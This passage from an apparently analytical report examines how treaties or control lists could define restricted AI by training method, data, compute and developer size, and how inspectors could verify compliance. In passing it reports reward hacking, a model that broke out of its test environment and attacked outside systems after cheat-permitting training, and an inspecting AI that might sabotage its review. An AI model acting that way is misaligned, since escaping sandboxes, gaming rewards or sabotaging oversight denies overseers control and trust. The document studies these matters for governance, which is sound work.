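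A rule against training on a model's chain of thought is about as precise as a rule on methods can be, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both broke it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of how graders had access to recent models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood, an outside research group, mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also found that a fraction of its runs had trained on the chain of thought, and traced this to several software configuration errors. An entry like this would need to require developers to keep training records, because a developer could sincerely declare that it had complied and be wrong.

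The companies' pauses in the summer of 2026 used broader categories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". This combines a technique, a generation of models and a purpose. In an agreement, the purpose would be the weak part, because a developer could call a model experimental during training and decide to release it afterwards. Smaller training runs continued while OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding some smaller experimental ones.

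OpenAI's new monitoring rule applies to all reinforcement learning and testing that involve tools, whatever their purpose, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider could tell from the code whether a model had tools, such as the ability to run programs. The model's capability level would be harder to establish, for the same reasons that make capability entries difficult. Monitoring also takes roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, so a rival would want evidence that the developer had done it.

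Anthropic chose which training to pause by environment, meaning a set of tasks together with the tools and scoring rules that a model practises with. It paused training in higher-risk environments for models it hadn't released yet, and several weeks later it had resumed most of this training. Earlier in the year, it had frozen all changes to the environments it used for its production models for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults, including tasks that a model could cheat on.

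The freeze was easy to apply because it covered every change, good or bad. Deciding which environments were faulty took more judgement. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. These reviewers worked for the developer, and no rival government was trying to mislead them. Inspectors from two countries would probably disagree more often.

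In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated test environment and attacked outside systems, while the version before this training did not misbehave as much. A control list could therefore also name methods that give models dangerous tendencies, even if they add no ability. Rival states might accept such an entry more readily than a ban on a technique that improves models, since developers gain little from rewarding their models for cheating.

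OpenAI has since adopted two more rules with fairly clear boundaries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. Inspectors could check a network connection without judging how dangerous a technique is.

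These measures limit how the companies train their models. None forbids anyone to study or publish a technique, and each company mostly judged its own compliance. The measures are good evidence that a cooperative developer can define what counts as a given method, but much weaker evidence that rival states could enforce the same definition against each other.

### Checking a ban on research

Scher, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, examines how governments could verify a research ban but leaves open which research they should ban. Of the 28 measures he lists, 8 concern secret projects, 12 concern declared organisations, 5 concern monitored chips, and 3 would keep dangerous models or knowledge from spreading.

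Some ways of detecting banned work need no new technology. Governments could protect whistleblowers, interview researchers, use their intelligence services and require several employees of each organisation to sign statements that it does no banned work. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. He points to the US securities regulator as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Signed statements are cheap, but a determined state could easily get around them.

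The number of people to monitor is manageable for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, although roughly 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Inspectors could track where specialists work and place auditors in organisations whose legitimate work resembles banned research. Governments could also pay specialists to do other work. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

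For declared organisations, Scher favours automated review. An AI system would read an organisation's code and experiment records but report only suspected violations, so that inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Inspectors would need proof that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They would also need to trust the system itself, which might sabotage the inspection.

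One of his more promising proposals is to review the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still discover a technique on a small hidden cluster, but it would reveal the technique by using it in a large monitored data centre. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a group without large clusters would have trouble telling which of its discoveries were useful. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute could also be a sign of banned research.

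Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. They would be harder to find than chemical or nuclear weapons programmes, because research needs few chips and no other bulky inputs. The problem will get worse as AI systems learn to do research. A hidden project today needs human specialists, who might talk to inspectors or leave, but later it may need only chips and a capable model, which it can copy as often as needed.

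Criminal penalties could still slow research considerably. Scher speculates that a ban would cut frontier AI research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress fell in the same proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. Progress might fall less than that, because automated researchers could replace many of the people who stopped, and the people who continued might be the most determined.

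### Altered methods, ordinary science and a guide to what works

A developer can evade a list of prohibited techniques by slightly altering a technique or renaming it, as the two routes to reinforcement learning show. The drafters could describe what a method does instead of naming it, as the chemical schedules do for whole families of molecules. But a laboratory can identify the structure that chemicals in a family share, and no comparable test exists for whether two pieces of training code are variants of one idea. A list of permitted techniques largely avoids this problem because a developer gains nothing by making a technique look new. However, a developer might try to disguise a new technique as a permitted one, so inspectors would have to read the code as well as the description.

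A list of permitted training methods would delay some harmless research. In the draft agreement, the list applies to any run larger than 16 H100s could complete in about a week. University groups rent that much computing, and they would have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve a new technique. Drafters could raise the size at which the list applies, but unapproved methods would then spread further before anyone reviewed them.

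Restrictions on research would harm ordinary science more than restrictions on use would. The earlier draft's clause on AI other than machine learning could have covered programs that plan delivery routes or check mathematical proofs. The later draft removed that clause but kept the restrictions on better AI chips, which many other fields also use. Its ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research would also affect people who never train a model. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents.

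The United States has tried similar restrictions before. Its arms export rules held back private work on cryptography until 1996. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent but note that nobody has settled whether this rule is constitutional. The Supreme Court might have decided the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

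An exact entry could also help the people it is meant to stop. To prohibit a technique clearly, the annex has to describe it, and readers can infer from the ban that the technique works. Keeping the entry secret would not solve this, because thousands of researchers would have to obey a rule they weren't allowed to read. The 1991 START I treaty on nuclear weapons had a classified part, but it dealt with the locations of the two governments' own weapons. Drafters could publish broad categories and answer questions privately, but the entry would then lose the precision that makes it enforceable. A list of permitted methods would reveal less, because it names only methods that the authorities already consider safe.

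Accidental discoveries would remain a problem under either kind of list. The draft agreement asks each government to set up a secure system for researchers to report prohibited techniques they discover by chance. The reports then go to the research division, to which every member state sends a representative. A scientist who followed the rules could therefore give a dangerous method to every member government. A small team of vetted experts could receive the reports instead, but each government would then have to trust the other countries' experts not to pass the method to their own governments.

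## Training data: listing datasets

Compute limits and lists of training methods apply regardless of what a model learns about. The same chips and code can produce a model of the weather or a model of viruses, depending on the data. An entry that names data could cover one and not the other, and it could apply before anyone plans a training run.

Drafters could name one dataset, such as a particular laboratory's measurements of a virus, or a category, such as the genetic sequences of viruses that infect humans, regardless of who collected them. They could also name models trained mainly on such data, which would put the duty on the model's developer and leave the data free for other uses. An inspector can identify a named dataset by its digital fingerprint, but removing a single record changes the fingerprint. A category still covers the altered copy, although somebody has to decide which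 records belong to it. An entry for models has to specify what share of the training data counts as "mainly".

### Narrow models and general ones

A control list could plausibly name data for specialised biological models, because these models learn from little besides biological data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters in these strings, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. If the developer leaves viral proteins out of the training data, the model has few other ways to learn about them.

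A general model can learn about viruses from textbooks, news reports and forum posts. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that the most competitive systems start from huge amounts of general data, so keeping a subject out may mean excluding much of it. The boundaries of the subject are also hard to define. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues screened documents for terms related to dangerous biology. In the last stage of training, a keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. The share fell to 4.96% when a second program checked the flagged documents in context, and a competent inspector could defend either figure.

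Hacking may have no separate category of training data to list, because much of the code and documentation that teaches a model to repair software also teaches it how software fails.

### What happened when developers left data out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several text models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from their list. They then asked the models questions about harmless biology closely related to dangerous work. The filtered models did no better than guessing on the hardest version of the test and showed no loss in other abilities. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

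The table compares this experiment with two on biological models. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins.

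| Model | Data left out | Effect on the targeted ability | Effect on other abilities | After further training on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text models, 6.9 billion weights | 8–9% of documents | Close to guessing on the hardest test | No loss observed | Resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |
| Evo 2, up to 40 billion weights | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Poor predictions for viruses that infect humans | Unknown, without an unfiltered version to compare | Some predictions improved |
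| Protein models, 8 million to 3 billion weights | Up to 4.8% of entries | Worse, especially in larger models | Little change | Nearly full recovery |

The protein experiment gives the best evidence of what filtering does, because each filtered model can be compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and Maiwald and colleagues compared the rankings with laboratory results. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. As model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the score of a model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. On other proteins, the two models' scores rose by almost exactly the same amount.

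However, most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses. For several other families, there was too little evidence to show any loss, or the loss was close to zero. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once. They caution that the tests measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

One test measured how well models with 650 million weights filled in missing parts of viral proteins. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries, from the training data reduced performance 63% as much as removing all viral proteins and their close relatives. This suggests that a narrow list entry could work. But the reduction was mostly limited to the virus families that had been left out, so the annex would need updating whenever a new family became a concern.

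Filtering is much less reliable once other people can change the model. O'Brien and colleagues' text models resisted further training on the removed subject more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. Training a model on deliberately false biology didn't help, and often raised its score on the dangerous subject. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all their protein models' lost performance on a modest budget, although larger models took more work.

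The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes justified publishing a model's weights by pointing to their filtering of its training data. This argument is weaker when the missing data are public, because filtering protects only if users cannot get those data. A duty to filter public data would therefore mainly restrain people who use the model as released.

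### The lower line for biological sequences

The revoked US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered that threshold to 10²³ for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

The clause gives no reason for the gap, but the size of biological models suggests one. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) puts Evo 2's training data at 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. *ViroBench* (2026) tested versions with up to 40 billion weights. If the largest version saw each nucleotide once, and each counts as one token, the usual formula gives:

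6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was 22 times the biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP but only about a forty-fifth of the general threshold of 10²⁶. A single threshold at 10²⁶ would have missed Evo 2, while one at 10²³ would have covered many ordinary chatbots. Even the lower threshold misses some useful models. By the same formula, the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a tenth of 10²³.

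The order didn't define "primarily." Suppose a developer trained the largest Evo 2 on another 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Biological data would then make up 48% of the tokens, and the total compute, about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would still be far below the general threshold. The developer could argue that neither threshold applied, even though the model had been trained on just as much DNA as before. The share also depends on the unit used. If each text token averages four characters, DNA would make up 48% of the tokens but only 19% of the characters. A limit on the amount of biological data would avoid both problems, since adding ordinary text wouldn't change that amount.

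The category was also very broad, covering sequences from wheat and yeast as well as dangerous viruses. Evo 2's developers would therefore have had to report it even though they had left the most worrying genomes out of its training data. The category didn't include laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which may matter more than sequences. Unlike a duty to report, a ban with the same wording would have stopped a lot of harmless biology.

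### Grading data by hazard

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes a more selective proposal, which sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

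| Level | Data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | None |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use, in a secure research environment |
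| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, approved scientists run their code where the data is held, and only checked results leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from removing the weights of models they train there. Such a facility would need far more computing power than today's health research sites have.

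The upper levels rest on the assumption that measurements of what viruses do are especially useful for building dangerous models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* likewise describes the shortage of such data as a current barrier. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If larger models could infer the rest of what viruses do from sequences, much of the dangerous data would be at Level 1 or already public, and the levels would need revising.

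The definitions aren't ready for an annex yet. Levels 1 to 4 cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this phrase vague and criticise existing US research rules for asking scientists to apply it. They propose that an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts turn the levels into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. An international body could do the same, and a laboratory could then check its records against the list, as with the chemical schedules. The scientist in charge would classify a project before collecting any data, with a guaranteed deadline for review and a right of appeal.

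*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access to a wide range of US biological data, partly because the existing collections are hard to use together. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (NTI, 2026) instead proposes grading the models and checking who uses them. This would cover a model trained on a combination of individually harmless datasets, but only while its weights stayed private.

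Restrictions could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the five levels would have worked in early 2020. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports the World Health Organization's position that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The exemption would have to take effect within days, since the most useful sharing happens before anyone knows how significant the outbreak is. Data released under it would also stay on the open internet permanently, and the pathogen could remain dangerous long after the outbreak ended.

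### Public, private and synthetic copies

Data already on the internet cannot be recalled, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) stresses, and most of the sequences that protein models need are public. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore apply their levels only to new data. This limit is sensible but reduces what a list entry can achieve. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites experts who doubt that withholding pathogen data would hold models back much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The doubt is strongest for sequences. A government has a better chance of controlling large sets of new measurements from the start, because producing them takes laboratories, staff and money, though automated laboratories are making this easier.

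Private copies of a dataset are hard to count because a university, a drug company and a defence laboratory may each hold the same measurements under different file names. A hidden marker in the data could help trace a leak, but Bloomfield and colleagues say such markers are difficult to keep intact when users edit the data. Their other suggestions include fake records that no legitimate project would need, so that any access to them raises an alarm.

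A developer could avoid listed data by training on synthetic data from another model, and an entry that covered only laboratory results would allow this. Level 1 avoids the problem by including protein structures that a model has predicted. For sequences, drafters could define the category by resemblance to listed viruses, whatever the source. Maiwald and colleagues did something similar when their broadest filter removed close relatives of viral proteins. Predicted measurements are harder to classify because a table of accurate predictions looks like a table of invented values, and only laboratory work would show which one is hazardous.

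### Checking that a developer didn't use listed data

To prove that it didn't use something, a developer has to account for everything it did use. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a way to do this without repeating the whole run:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint. It gives inspectors fingerprints of the checkpoints and of the data used between them, so it can't change the record later.
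2. After training, the inspectors choose some stretches of the run.
3. The developer supplies the data and checkpoints for those stretches, and the inspectors compare them with the fingerprints.
4. The inspectors repeat the training from one checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the next.

Inspectors can repeat parts of a training run to check which data was used, then search that data for listed material. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) says that repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and that developers would probably refuse to reveal their data. The check would therefore have to run somewhere that hides the data from the inspectors. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) found that small hardware differences build up as training continues, so each repeated part must be short and inspectors must accept a slightly different result.

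The number of stretches inspectors need to repeat depends on where the listed data could be. Suppose a run of 550 billion tokens is divided into 10,000 equal stretches, and the inspectors repeat 300 of them, chosen at random. If the developer had put 300 million listed tokens into six stretches, the inspectors would have about a 17% chance of choosing at least one of the six. Searching the entire record would take much less compute than repeating the run, but the developer could have falsified the record for those six stretches.

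Shuffling the data helps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists a verifiably random data order among the possible safeguards against a faked run, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shows how a developer could commit to the random order in advance. The 300 million tokens would then be spread over the whole run, about 30,000 in each stretch, and an honest record of any one stretch would reveal some of them. A false record would be harder to detect, because those tokens would be only 0.05% of the stretch and leaving them out might make too small a difference to distinguish from hardware noise. Choi and colleagues also use the fact that a model's memorization of training data is unusually strong for a short time after training on it, which can show whether a given item was really used.

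Most such tests can show only that a developer used an item. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a method meant to prove, with formal guarantees, that a developer did not use one. The paper describes earlier mathematical proofs of training as expensive, and some work only for tiny models. The method appeared in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to look for weaknesses.

All of these methods need a complete record of training from the first step. A developer that builds on someone else's open model usually has no such record for the earlier training. Inspectors also need a way to recognise listed data. For a named dataset, they could compare fingerprints of individual entries, but for a category they would need a program that recognises hazardous material. Building one may require a collection of that material, which the inspectorate would then have to guard.

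Inspectors also have to know that the run took place. A single H100 chip at 40% utilisation could train the largest of Maiwald and colleagues' protein models in a little over five months, so monitoring large data centres would not reveal a run of that size. For narrow biological models, inspecting the laboratories and archives that hold the listed data, and checking their access logs, would be more practical. This would work best for companies and universities. A government that ran its own laboratories would control the data and the logs, so other states would again need whistleblowers or spies to find out what it had trained.

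## Entries that combine several units

Drafters can combine units, as several existing laws already do. A data entry can cover a virus model too small for any compute limit to affect, but it does little against hacking. A capability test can cover both dangers, but only after someone has built the model and decided to test it.

Combined entries tend to work in stages. An easily measured criterion, usually training compute, alerts the authority to a model early, and a slower test then determines which duties apply. The first criterion will miss some models and cover others for no good reason, so the authority needs a way to add models and developers need a way to have theirs exempted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with separate functions, none of which can replace the others. It proposes using capability and risk thresholds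 to help decide whether a developer may take a high-stakes step.

Whether an entry joins its criteria with "and" or "or" affects which models it covers and how many developers have to test theirs. Suppose one criterion is more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and the other is passing a hacking test. If a model has to meet both, the entry excludes a small model that hacks well. If either is enough, the entry covers that model, but every developer of a small model has to run the test to find out whether it is covered. A staged entry avoids most of this testing by requiring the test only for models above the compute threshold. It then misses small models that hack well, unless the authority has another way to find them.

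The compute threshold also has to match the capability it stands for. Experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit found it hard to translate between thresholds set in different terms, such as capabilities and risk, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds that combine compute and test results might improve on existing ones without any loss, but finds no scientific consensus on compute thresholds yet.

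### The EU's procedure, from notice to list

The AI Act has the most developed procedure of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model can count as having systemic risk either because it has high-impact capabilities or because the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators presume high-impact capabilities when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model trained with less compute also qualifies if tests show that it matches the most advanced models.

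The procedure normally starts with a notice from the developer. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows two weeks from when the model meets the condition or when the developer learns that it will. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, links this early notice to developers' practice of allocating computing power in advance. Suppose a developer plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. The run will reach the EU's threshold after five days, but the developer knows this when it approves the plan, so the notice may be due before training starts.

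The developer can argue in its notice that the model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. If the Commission isn't convinced, the classification stands. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best, but an exception is hard to prove. A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and Recital 111 acknowledges that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. A developer that sends its notice before training has no test results to offer.

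The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria for it to consider: the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. The annex doesn't rank them, and it gives a figure only for business reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. An invoicing assistant could reach that number without any dangerous ability, while a small company's hacking model might have fifty customers. In both cases the Commission would have to look beyond the number of users, which the annex allows.

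The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, for example when it learns of one whose developer didn't notify it, or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, they can issue an alert, with reasons, if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to the implementing rules in Springlex's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025). That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to designate the model.

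Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, the developer could argue that other models have overtaken its own, though its own will be no less capable than before. Article 52 gives this right only to developers of designated models, not to those whose models are covered because they crossed the compute threshold.

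The Commission can amend both Annex XIII and the compute threshold by delegated act. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but in practice the Commission judges when a change is necessary. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Finally, the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This list would be the closest thing to an annex of named AI models, although models would be added through a procedure rather than a negotiation. The Commission's page on Article 52 describes the duty but names no models, so it doesn't show whether the Commission has designated any.

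### Compute lines that don't wait for a test

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses compute to decide both what developers may train and what inspectors examine. It requires approval for training runs of 10²² FLOP or more and bans new runs above 10²⁴, a tenth of the compute at which the EU asks for a notice. Regulators can apply these limits without testing a finished model, which is essential to drafters who want to prevent the model from existing.

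The drawback is that the ban also covers a great deal of ordinary work. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so under the agreement a developer could not train a similar model, even a harmless one. People could keep using existing models.

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits research and unmonitored chips to keep its compute thresholds effective, whereas the EU uses its extra criteria to correct the compute threshold's errors.

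Members could revise the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. They would face pressure to lower them as methods improve, whereas the EU has faced pressure to raise its own. Scher and colleagues keep the executive council small, initially just the United States and China, so that it can change the rules faster, but every other country would then have to obey limits it had no vote on.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government would have much evidence for a particular threshold. Participants at an OECD expert meeting in November 2024 suggested that a threshold makes sense where risk rises substantially once some value is passed, as with speed limits (OECD, 2025). Nobody has identified such a value for training compute. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds low because they believe that setting them too high could lead to human extinction. A government that thinks this unlikely would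 have little reason to accept a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, though it might accept monitoring.

### Adding the size of the developer

Under some laws, a developer's duties also depend on its revenue. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must report serious safety incidents, but only those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, combines compute and revenue in a similar way. Because a developer has to meet both conditions, the revenue test can only reduce the number of companies with the heavier duties.

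In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should focus on the large companies that develop the most advanced AI rather than on individual models. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development.

Much of what matters for safety happens at the level of the company, such as how it protects its model weights and what it lets unreleased models do on its own computers. A spending trigger also doesn't depend on how a developer divides its computing between experiments and the final training run. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but a spending trigger would have kept OpenAI under supervision because its projected spending on research computing was still rising.

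The main objection is that a small company can hold a dangerous model. A start-up that distils a leading model might have a few million dollars in revenue and a few dozen staff. Revenue is an especially poor measure because a well-funded laboratory can spend billions before it sells anything. Companies can also move risky work into a separate firm. California's rule on affiliated companies guards against this, but it works only if regulators can find out who controls whom.

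These problems would be worse in an agreement between states. A military laboratory has no revenue, and its government may keep its spending secret. Even if inspectors identified the right organisation, they would still need to know which of its models a restriction covers. A developer-based trigger suits duties a whole organisation can carry out, such as securing its computers and reporting incidents, but it would be a poor basis for banning a particular model.

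### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how governments and companies should use different kinds of threshold (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379, 166 (43.8%) took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and could skip any.

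| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Capability thresholds should determine when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| Capability thresholds should determine whether a company may deploy a system | 0.79 |
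| Capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses | 0.50 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |

These averages broadly favour a staged entry, which uses compute to select models and capabilities to decide on safeguards. But the experts' concern about the tests was nearly as strong as their support for the thresholds that depend on them. They also disagreed more about the statement that some thresholds should use training compute than about any other statement in the survey.

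Support for stopping development depended on how the statement described the danger. It averaged 0.50 for capability thresholds in general, 0.83 for companies that couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and 1.27 for "red lines", which the survey defined as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Experts who disagree about compute may therefore still accept a prohibition based on an alarming enough ability.

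Many respondents had no firm view on the details. On whether there should be at least two levels of compute threshold, 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed and another 13.7% said they didn't know. On using capability thresholds to pause development, 21.7% neither agreed nor disagreed.

People who worked for companies gave the use of compute to select systems an average rating of −0.17, compared with 0.79 among everyone else. This comparison may involve very few people, perhaps 12 from companies and 33 others. Schuett and colleagues report five such differences, and in all five the company average is a multiple of 1/12 and the other average is a multiple of 1/33.

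A public consultation with 45 participants had similar results. Twenty-six said compute thresholds should complement other thresholds, three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on how people use a system and how widely they use it, which would not depend on the model alone.

The survey is better evidence of what this group believed than of which thresholds work. Nearly a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States, and another 30% in Britain or France. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds are a good tool, and they warn that the survey may have implied that thresholds are. They also defined a capability threshold as a combination of abilities and adequate safeguards, so the ratings don't apply directly to an entry that names an ability alone. The experts answered just as developers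 were learning to get much more from training after the first long run, which has since weakened the link between compute and ability. None of the statements concerned a treaty between rivals, where a threshold that every expert likes could still fail for lack of inspectors.

### One entry and three models

A hypothetical entry shows how the stages work together. It lists the ability to take over a named simulated company network in at least half of attempts, and it has four rules.

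1. A developer must notify an international inspectorate before training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It must also notify before releasing any model that it distilled or fine-tuned from a notified one.
2. Inspectors give every model above the compute line a full test of 100 runs. Distilled and fine-tuned models get ten runs, followed by the full test if any of the ten succeeds.
3. A model that passes the full test goes on the list, and its developer must secure the weights and restrict access. A model that fails is clear for six months, or until somebody trains it further.
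4. An expert panel can order a test of any other model.

In a hypothetical example, a large company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that lacks the listed ability. A start-up uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model, partly on answers from another company's notified model, and it succeeds in 70% of attempts. A security firm fine-tunes the large company's model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 2% of the original compute and the same amount the start-up used for its whole model. The fine-tuned model also succeeds in 70% of attempts.

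| What the entry names | Large model, without the ability | Distilled model, with it | Fine-tune, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered needlessly | Missed | Covered only if the total includes the original training |
| The ability | Not covered | Covered once someone tests it | Covered once someone tests it |
| Particular models | Not covered | Missed until someone names it | Missed until someone names it |
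| Distillation as a method | Not covered | Covered, like every harmless distilled model | Missed |
| Particular datasets | Covered only if it used a listed one | Covered only if it used a listed one | Covered only if it used a listed one |
| Developers with revenue above $500 million | Covered needlessly | Missed | Missed |
| The combined entry | Tested, then cleared | Listed, if the start-up gives notice or the panel acts | Listed, if the firm gives notice or the panel acts |

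The combined entry works well for the large model. If the model succeeds in 4 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate is 1% to 10%, far below the pass mark. After sending a notice and waiting for a test, the company can carry on.

Inspectors could easily identify the start-up's model once they had it, because a model that succeeds 70% of the time would almost never fail ten times in a row. Getting the model to them is harder, because a start-up that copied a competitor's model through false accounts probably wouldn't report it. Only the panel could then order a test, and by the time it had grounds for suspicion, the start-up might have published the weights.

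The fine-tune exposes a weakness in the exemption. The large company's model failed the test, so under this entry the company may publish it. The clearance ends when somebody trains the model further, but a group that downloads it to attack networks won't report having done so. Inspectors could fine-tune a copy themselves beforehand to see what abilities it might gain. Matching the security firm's 2% would take 1,000 H100s almost four months at 40% utilisation, which is too much for a routine test. The inspectors can therefore establish only that the model lacks the ability after as much training as they can do.

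The EU's one-third rule would not help here, since the security firm used only 2% of the original compute. The European Commission says not every fine-tune should count as a new model, which is sensible for most fine-tunes. The invented entry instead requires a notice about every fine-tune, however small.

The limits that Scher and colleagues propose would make all three models illegal, because the large model's original training, the start-up's run and the security firm's fine-tuning each exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. If inspectors can find the runs, these limits would protect better than the invented entry. But they would also ban the harmless large model and every other new model of the start-up's size.

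### The cost in testing and discretion

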